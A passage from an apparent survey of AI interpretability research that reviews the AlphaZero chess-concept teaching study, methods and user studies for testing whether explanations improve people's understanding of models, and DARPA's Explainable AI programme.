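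The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they took positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others that it considered worse. They then looked for a direction *v* in activation space that satisfied

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

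where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and worse continuations. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also kept the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible, so that the direction would involve few neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Their activations at two successive steps are (2, 1) and (3, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (1, 3) and (1, 2) in the worse one. The first neuron is more active in the preferred continuation at both steps, so *v* = (1, 0) works. The second neuron is less active in the preferred continuation at the first step, so (0, 1) does not.

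Most directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected other positions in which AlphaZero's plan satisfied the same inequalities. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions, tested it on the rest and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

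The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers derived one set of directions, *hᵢ*, from grandmasters' games and another, *aᵢ*, from AlphaZero's games. They measured how well *k* directions from each set could rebuild *v*:

novelty = min_β ‖*v* − Σβᵢ*hᵢ*‖² − min_γ ‖*v* − Σγᵢ*aᵢ*‖²

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. Concepts had to score above zero for every *k* tested, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. An idea that grandmasters know but seldom play could still pass this test.

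### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

The students were four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, different from the other players'. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. Each set had about four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players never saw a name for any concept.

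| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

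All four players improved, but the sample is small. If the lessons had no effect and each concept score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be increases about 5% of the time. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but the second set could still have been easier by chance.

The study also had no control group, so it could not rule out that the grandmasters learned to look for less natural moves in general instead of learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who already search for such moves routinely. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. In a similar comparison the researchers ran with their AI students, those trained on one concept also improved on random positions,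 so at least part of what they learned was general.

The study is therefore fair evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices in one session, but weak evidence that they learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports an earlier, similar case in Go, where human players improved by moving away from traditional strategies after seeing new ones from DeepMind's AlphaGo.

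### Learning from examples and learning a name

Examples let a learner use a concept without first translating it into familiar words, which might distort it. The grandmasters could find some of AlphaZero's moves even though nobody had explained what the moves had in common. But a player who solves two puzzles out of four cannot easily tell whether they misunderstood the concept or applied it badly. Two players who studied the same puzzles could also form different ideas of the concept and have no easy way to notice.

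The researchers had this difficulty too. They could best describe the bishop concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, but said it was not clear exactly what its examples had in common. To learn more, they mapped how it related to named concepts, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces.

A name can help people learn a concept even if it carries no information. In an experiment described in *The role of language in emotion*, people learned which imaginary aliens to approach and which to avoid. Everyone was told whether each answer was right, and some also saw a nonsense word for the alien's category. *Categorization in infancy* reports that adults given labels learned faster and made fewer errors. In *Mind Melds*, nonsense labels also made different people's concepts more alike than shared visual experience alone did. These experiments used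 simple visual categories, so it is uncertain whether a made-up name would have helped the grandmasters, who would still have needed examples to learn anything from it.

### Whether a new word has a meaning people can share

A new word is useful for communication only if it has the same meaning for people and the model. Even an ordinary English word can affect models in ways people don't expect. The word "lack" makes two models give short answers, which no English speaker would expect. Putting a synonym into a prompt shows how it affects the model, but not what a person understands by it.

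*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person has learned a machine concept by having them predict its value on new examples and comparing their predictions with the machine's values. For a chess concept, a player would judge which new positions it applies to. The grandmasters instead had to find AlphaZero's move, which a strong player can sometimes do without knowing the concept. If the predictions are wrong, the person and the model can discuss more examples, much as some teams in DARPA's programme agreed on terms with their users.

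Some units may have no single meaning to name. Coining a word for the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts would hide the fact that it responds to unrelated things. Pierucci and colleagues therefore require a candidate for an unnamed concept to be reliably identifiable and to have reproducible effects when researchers change it. They also expect attempts to describe it to give weak or unstable results. This last sign is ambiguous, because a poor labelling method also gives unstable results for familiar concepts.

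There may also be real concepts that people cannot learn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation from "alien" concepts, which cannot be translated into human terms. It argues that interpretability may be fundamentally flawed if alien concepts are important to how models work.

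A failed lesson does not show that a concept is beyond human understanding. Five of the 13 chess concepts produced no improvement, but the grandmasters had limited time and could not try their own moves against AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this to teach the concepts better. If people could not learn a concept, researchers could still warn users whenever it was active, but could not explain what it meant.

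## Measuring whether an explanation improves a user's understanding

A label can accurately describe a unit that affects the output without improving any user's mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and what it will do. Testing whether an explanation improves that understanding requires an experiment with people, and the result depends heavily on the task they perform.

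### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the system's output |
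| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for people's judgement | A program counts how many features an explanation uses |

Testing real users on real tasks gives the strongest evidence, but it is expensive and the users are hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much explanations written by people help with the same task, as a baseline. Simplified tasks allow larger samples, because laypeople can do them. Scoring explanations with a formula costs least, but the score is only as good as the evidence that it tracks something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this method most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation involved.

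The automatic scores for neuron labels and the reconstruction scores for natural language autoencoders are functionally grounded. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most evaluation in explainable AI is also functionally grounded, partly because user studies are slow and costly.

### Satisfaction scales and mental-model tests

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) hypothesizes that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Any of these links could fail, so the paper proposes a separate measure for each stage.

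Their satisfaction scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For example, users rate how strongly they agree that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete and helps them judge when to trust the system. The scale measures whether users feel they understand.

To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting which statements were essential. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. The bad ones were also easy to spot because they were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but Baer and colleagues describe it as widely used but not psychometrically validated.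 Even if the scale measures satisfaction accurately, satisfied users may not understand the system.

Tests of the mental model itself ask users to show what they know. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods, including these:

- Prediction: the user predicts what the system will do in new cases and says why.
- Teach-back: the user explains the system in their own words.
- Diagramming: the user draws how the parts of the system affect one another.
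- Glitch detection: the user looks for mistakes planted in an explanation.

To score a teach-back, a researcher can break an expert's explanation into separate claims and count how many appear in the user's explanation. The expert's explanation of cruise control contains six claims, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of the six has a mental model that is 50% complete by this measure, though the researcher would have to count the user's false claims separately.

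Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because their results can conflict. In one study they cite, people with better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or mistaken understanding of it. The literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found that few studies had examined mental models directly, and that these studies relied on self-reports or interviews after the experiment.

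### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is the most common prediction test. The user sees an input and predicts the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, the user sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to get a different output. Other researchers make the change themselves and ask the user to predict the new output.

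A high score in forward simulation means little without a comparison group that saw no explanations. Suppose a network sorts photographs into bicycles and wheelchairs, and gets 16 of 20 test photographs right. Users who have studied its explanations predict its answer for 17 of the 20, or 85%. Guessing would score 50%, but someone who knows nothing about the network could score 80% by naming the object in each photograph. Those predictions would match the network's 16 right answers and miss its four mistakes.

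| Group | Correct predictions when the network is right | Correct predictions when it is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% |
| With explanations | 15 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 85% |

The gain from the explanations is

accuracy with explanations − accuracy without = 85% − 80% = 5 percentage points.

The overall gain is small because users can answer correctly on most of the test photographs without knowing anything about the network. On the four mistakes, accuracy rises from 0% to 50%. A test that included more mistakes would show more clearly what users had learned.

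Both groups should practise on the same photographs and see the network's answers to them. Otherwise, the gain would include whatever people learn from practising with the photographs and answers. The groups must also be large enough. With 50 people in each and a standard deviation of 17 points in their scores, the 95% margin of error on the gain is 1.96 × 17 × √(2/50), or about 7 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be chance.

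Researchers must also decide whether users can see explanations during the test. An explanation that highlights "pedals" as evidence for "bicycle" almost gives away the answer, so a correct prediction shows that the user can read the explanation, but not that they have learned how the network behaves.

### Early results

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. LIME gives each feature of an input a weight for its effect on the output. Anchor gives a rule that is enough to produce the output. Of the other three, one shows how an input would have to change for the model to put it in another class, one gives a similar example (a prototype), and one combines the other four methods.

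*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new examples without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an example with its correct label, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version.

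Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model on tables of data, and prototypes helped in counterfactual simulation. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help. Some explanations may have failed to help because participants had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. Arora and colleagues alternated training and testing in their study to reduce this problem.

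*HIVE* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods for explaining image models on nearly 1,000 people. GradCAM produces heatmaps, BagNet scores small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with learned examples. The explanations made people trust the model's predictions, even wrong ones, and did not help them tell which were right.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this test was flawed for the two methods based on learned examples, because participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and did not see the activation values that the models use to compare images. They may therefore have been judging a less informative version of the explanation.

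*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people on methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. How much each method helped varied widely across three realistic scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, participants learned from highlighted images and then predicted the model's output for new ones. The methods' faithfulness scores had no clear relation to how well people predicted. On some sets of images, people predicted less accurately with the more faithful explanations, possibly because those explanations were more complex.

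### Why liking an explanation is poor evidence

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, such as machines, until they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Hoffman and colleagues note that asking people to spell out their understanding can correct it. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describes a study of AI explanations by Chromik and colleagues in which users' ratings fell after a test of their mental model. Users are therefore likely to give higher ratings on a questionnaire before such a test than after it.

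Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that even people's preferences between explanations depended on the task. Their simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 65 people judged the food themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. Everyone in these groups used both kinds of explanation.

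| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people judged the food themselves, most preferred the ingredient list, although they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with it than with the similar plates. The prediction task would also have misled a designer, because people rated the similar plates higher but showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

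The researchers suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Predicting an AI's decisions from its explanations requires studying them, but someone judging a plate of food can ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. When 11 more people judged the food while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, so asking users to think aloud, a common way of studying them, can change what they do.

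Misleading explanations can also raise trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias.

These results limit what forward simulation can establish. Baer and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement. If an explanation cannot help people predict a model's outputs under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve their decisions, but passing the test does not guarantee better decisions.

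### Varying how correct the explanation is

Baer and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations produce better understanding, in a study with 200 people and a simulated AI whose reasoning was known exactly. If they always did, researchers could improve faithfulness scores and skip most user studies.

Each participant saw a jagged line made of 200 points. The AI used only one stretch of 30 points, and classified the line as A if that stretch contained an added peak and B if it contained an added valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the stretch was hard to find by eye. A heatmap showed which stretch the AI had used, but not which class it had chosen. To make the explanations less correct, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch the AI had used.

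Each person saw heatmaps of only one quality. They made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each one, then made 20 test predictions without feedback. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average prediction accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
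| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Users' accuracy was clearly lower at 70% faithfulness than at 100%. Lowering faithfulness further to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out an additional loss of ten points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Understanding therefore seems to fall sharply somewhere between 100% and 70%. If real explanations behave the same way, a method that improved from 55% to 70% would score much better on faithfulness without being more useful to users.

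The averages combine very different individual results. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed close to chance. With the two worst kinds of heatmap, nobody got more than 75% right. A perfect heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what mattered there. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and never mentioned the line underneath.

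Some participants predicted well without correctly describing the rule. Of the 23 best predictors in the group with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of the other 11 may have been unable to put what they had learned into words. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, which a prediction test alone would not detect.

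Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to their understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were near zero when they were not. Users usually cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, so their ratings are least reliable when the explanation is unfaithful and they need a warning.

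Every group had heatmaps, so the study cannot show whether the worst ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. It also used one simple rule and one kind of error, and real explanations can go wrong in other ways.

### How people reason with feature attributions

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) included a group without explanations and studied how people use an explanation to make a prediction. In one task, an AI sorts wines into two types using five attributes, such as alcohol and acidity. An importance explanation uses bars to show how much each attribute mattered. An attribution explanation also shows which type each attribute favoured.

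Suppose alcohol pushes towards type 2 with strength 3, sulphates push the same way with strength 1, and acidity pushes towards type 1 with strength 2. The attributions add up to 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 in favour of type 2, so the answer is type 2. The importance bars show only 3, 1 and 2, and the user has to remember which way each attribute pushes.

The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the AI's answers. The students shown attributions all ended up adding the bars, at least roughly. Of those shown importance bars, some recalled the missing directions and then added the bars. Others picked the attributes with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the attributes' values, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Some found the bars confusing and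 stopped using them.

In the main study, 335 people practised on ten cases in each of two sessions, then predicted the AI's answers both with and without explanations in view. A further 165 had failed a check on whether they could read the display, so the results describe people who understood at least what the bars meant. Average accuracy was:

| Training and test | Income | Forest type | Wine |
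|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Attributions, visible in the test | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Attributions, hidden in the test | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance, visible in the test | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance, hidden in the test | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |

Visible attributions greatly improved accuracy on all three tasks, including by 36.7 percentage points on forest types. When the researchers hid the attributions, accuracy on forest types was 1.4 points below that of people who had never seen any. Those who had seen them had apparently read the answer off the bars and learned almost nothing about the AI. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people generally kept some of what they had learned. Their detailed results support this less strongly, because only one of the six comparisons between hidden explanations and no explanations,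 the one for importance bars on the wine task, was statistically significant.

The researchers inferred the online participants' strategies by writing each strategy as a small program and finding the one that best matched each person's answers. Each program had a limited memory that gave more weight to recent and similar cases. With importance bars in view, 37–39% of sessions matched adding up, the most accurate strategy, and another 22–35% matched a strategy that ignores the explanation. Once the attributions were hidden, only 32–65% still matched adding up. About 14% of participants were best described as guessing.

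These shares are estimates that depend on how well the programs imitate people. By one measure, the programs matched individual answers better than three standard machine-learning models did. By another, which penalises complexity, two of those models did better for attributions. The practical lesson is more secure because the interviews also support it. Showing the direction of each effect led people to one sensible strategy, while leaving it out led them to several, some wrong.

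### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Users can also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation showed how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Four people inferred that if a feature had lowered the score, increasing that feature would raise the score. This doesn't follow, because a higher value might lower the score further. Another explanation was a curve showing how one applicant's score would change as one feature varied. All nine people took the curve's shape or size as a sign of how important the feature was to the current score.

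Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky. They leave out details of how they work, and users guess at those details when they want an answer the explanation cannot give. Showing users several explanations together did not reliably correct this. Users tended to pick a favourite and treat apparent agreement from the others as confirmation. When a chatbot supplied the right explanation for each question, users often kept their original misunderstanding.

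The researchers then tested a chatbot that addresses the misunderstanding. In the test, 316 online participants studied either the feature contributions or the curves. One group had no chatbot. For a second group, the chatbot pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question and said why. For a third group, it also supplied one that could answer it. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot, in which "cannot tell from this explanation" was the right answer to six of the ten questions.

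| Help before the test | Contributions: answerable questions | Contributions: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also supplies another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The people with a chatbot had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, since that would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions. But they spent longer on the task, which may explain some of the improvement. Even with the most help, they missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

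People often seem to need such help, because about 77% of the questions they asked the chatbot could not be answered from the explanation they were shown. Ratings again did not reveal the problem. One group recognised the limits of the curves nearly four times as often as another, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of understanding include questions that cannot be answered from the explanation.

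## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and its user studies

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid eleven teams to build AI systems that explain their outputs, and to test the explanations on people. Clancey writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that the programme aimed to help end users better understand, trust and manage AI systems. An end user here is someone who relies on a system's output to do a job and may know nothing about machine learning.

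### Analysts and operators

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme's plans and first year of work. Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation. The programme had two test areas, each based on a military job. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of images, video and text. The software raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which recommendations to report and which to investigate further. In autonomy, an operator sends a drone or other autonomous system on a mission, reviews an explanation of what it did, and decides which tasks to give it next.

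An analyst judges one recommendation at a time and can look at the evidence for it, while an operator has to predict what a system will do on future missions. An explanation of one decision therefore helps the operator only if it reveals something about later decisions.

DARPA started from the view that the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to explain. It illustrated this with a graph that Gunning and Aha call notional, meaning that it wasn't based on measurements. Teams could train a neural network to learn more explainable features, choose a type of model that is easier to interpret, or experiment on a finished model and build a simpler one that imitates it.

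### The evaluation plan

Five of the eleven teams worked on data analytics, three on autonomy and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

In IHMC's model, which follows Hoffman and colleagues, an explanation should improve the user's mental model of the system, which should then lead to better performance and appropriate trust. An explanation may at first produce either trust or mistrust, but with a better mental model the user should come to rely on the system only when that is justified. Some mistrust can therefore be a good result. For example, someone who learns that a drone cannot detect power lines should trust it less near them.

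The evaluation plan had five measures: the quality of the explanation against set criteria, user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance. Hoffman and colleagues suggested ShadowBox Lite as a quick way to assess the mental model. The user completes a self-explanation exercise and then sees an expert's list of good and bad points. This method saves researchers from collecting and analysing a long account from every user.

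The plan also had four experimental conditions. Suppose a team has built a system that helps analysts find bicycles in street photographs, and the analysts reach these accuracies:

| Condition | System | Explanations | Analysts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Best existing system | None | 80% |
| Without explanation | New explainable system | None | 76% |
| Partial explanation | New explainable system | Some parts removed | 81% |
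| With explanation | New explainable system | Complete | 82% |

The explanations add 6 percentage points (82 − 76). But without them the new system is 4 points worse than the old one, so analysts gain only 2 points by switching. The partial explanation provides 5 of the 6 points, so the parts removed contribute little. A study that compared only the new system with and without explanations would show the 6-point gain, but not how little analysts gain by switching or how little the removed parts contribute.

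### Where the names came from

Several teams planned to explain their systems through named concepts. Raytheon BBN, whose team included Bau from the Network Dissection study, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could produce explanations like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The system also highlighted the parts of the image associated with the neurons that most influenced its decision, which gave some basis for the word "because" that the match alone would not.

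Oregon State University trained a second network to express the logic of each decision in a small set of features. The features had no names, so experts in the task wrote a description for each. Programmers could also name some concepts in advance, such as types of reward, and build them into the network during training, much as in a concept bottleneck.

Charles River Analytics started with concepts that users had defined. Its program probed a network to find how the network represented each concept, then ran experiments that included or removed the concept and recorded how the output changed. It turned the results into a causal model, which it presented to the user as a narrative. Of these approaches, this one tested most directly whether a named concept affects the output. The team applied it to a pedestrian detector and to an agent that played the Atari game Amidar.

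The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) wanted its drone system and the system's users to establish which terms the explanations should use and what each meant. Without shared definitions, a label can be accurate in the researcher's sense of the word but mislead a user who understands it differently.

When Gunning and Aha wrote, most of this work was still at the demonstration stage. By the end of the programme, Raytheon BBN's team reported in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) that fixed explanations, including heatmaps and lists of feature names, had limited but mostly positive effects. Simple explanations helped people estimate how competent a system was, but only slightly improved their predictions of whether it would succeed on a particular example. The team gives no separate figure for the feature names.

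### Oregon State's four kinds of explanation

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of an AI agent on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four areas each turn. It had learned by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each attack, and it chose the attack with the highest estimate.

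The researchers trained the agent to make a separate estimate for each of six named types of reward. The total is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q꜀*(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the attack and the sum runs over the reward types *c*. Suppose three of the types matter in a given situation:

| Reward type | Attack area 1 | Attack area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 40 | 30 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 90 | 60 |
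| Friendly fort damaged | −50 | −20 |
| Total | 80 | 70 |

The agent attacks area 1 even though the bars show a higher expected harm to friendly forts. The bars are faithful in that the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers they show.

The other explanation was a set of heatmaps. A program changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much each reward estimate changed. The heatmaps showed objects with a larger effect as brighter. One group of participants saw the reward bars, another saw the heatmaps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither.

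Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did and, in some groups, an explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct points.

Only people who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). When the researchers combined the groups, those who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (*p* = 0.012). The same comparison for heatmaps gave weaker evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.086). These results do not establish that both explanations together work better than reward bars alone.

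Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, 10 had seen the heatmaps.

Only eight people noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, and all eight had seen the reward bars. During training, the agent sometimes made random attacks, including some on its own side, and its estimates included the resulting penalties. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates still included those penalties. Someone who watched only the agent's moves would have had little chance of noticing this, because the agent appeared never to attack its own side unless it had no other option.

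The prediction results were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. On four decisions, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither used a simple rule that happened to be right, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy.

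Using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A designer going by the written descriptions alone would show both, but someone who needs quick predictions might do better with fewer explanations.

### Giving users a procedure

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) suggest in their account of the project, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, that people may struggle to form a coherent mental model of an agent that has no coherent model of its own. The team therefore built a second agent for a game based on StarCraft 2. This agent predicts how the game will develop after each possible move and searches through the predictions. Its explanation shows part of that search as a tree.

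The researchers gave 11 people explanations with the tree and 11 people explanations without the predictions. The group with the tree made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the other group made 20. The tree contained more to remark on, and the count included remarks of confusion, so the difference shows that people used the explanation more when it included the tree, but not that they understood the agent better.

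The team also noticed that participants had to invent their own way of studying the explanations, so it gave them a procedure adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from training exercises. For each decision, users say what they expect to happen, what happened, why, and what they would change. In early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, and some used the tree to show that the agent's predictions were wrong.

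Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then ran an experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but had no background in AI. The participants watched the agent lose a game and looked for faults in its reasoning at two points, where the explanation contained ten known faults. In one fault, the agent predicted two new soldiers of one type in the next round, although the only building that produced them could make just one. Everyone saw the same explanation, but only 33 people used the review procedure.

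| Average per person | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten faults found (recall) | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault (precision) | 11.6% | 17.9% |

Precision rose along with recall, although more reports usually mean more false alarms. Khanna and colleagues write that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find each fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Going by recall, they found about three times as many faults. Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to see.

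The procedure changed several things at once. People using it answered more questions, had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could attach their own labels to the problems they found. They also spent significantly longer on the task, which could account for some of the improvement. Everyone in the experiment had an explanation, so the results show that a procedure helps people use one but don't measure how much the explanation itself helped.

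People who wrote more labels based on ideas about AI ("bad prediction"), arithmetic ("battlefield counting issues") or the game itself found more faults, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.54. Writing labels that merely numbered the problems was not associated with finding more faults. Writing a meaningful label may have helped people recognise the same fault elsewhere, but people who understood the faults may have written better labels.

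### Rutgers and the radiologists

Rutgers University's team explained an AI's answer by showing users other examples. Its method, Bayesian Teaching, chooses the examples from which a learner would be most likely to infer what the AI concluded. If Θ is the AI's answer and *D* is a possible set of examples, the probability of choosing *D* is

*P*_T(*D* | Θ) = *P*_L(Θ | *D*) *P*_T(*D*) / Σ *P*_L(Θ | *D′*) *P*_T(*D′*).

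Here *P*_L(Θ | *D*) is the probability that a learner who has seen *D* would infer the AI's answer, *P*_T(*D*) is any prior preference for certain sets, and the sum is over all the sets *D′* the method could choose. Suppose there are three equally preferred sets, from which a learner would infer the answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These probabilities add up to 1.5, so the method chooses the first set with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, the second with probability 0.33 and the third with probability 0.07.

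In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used the method to explain an AI that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest x-rays. Each set had four x-rays: one where the AI had correctly found the condition, one where it had correctly ruled it out, one false alarm and one miss. A program acting as the learner adjusted its decision thresholds using only these four x-rays, then classified the target image. The method therefore depends on the program learning from examples in roughly the way a radiologist would.

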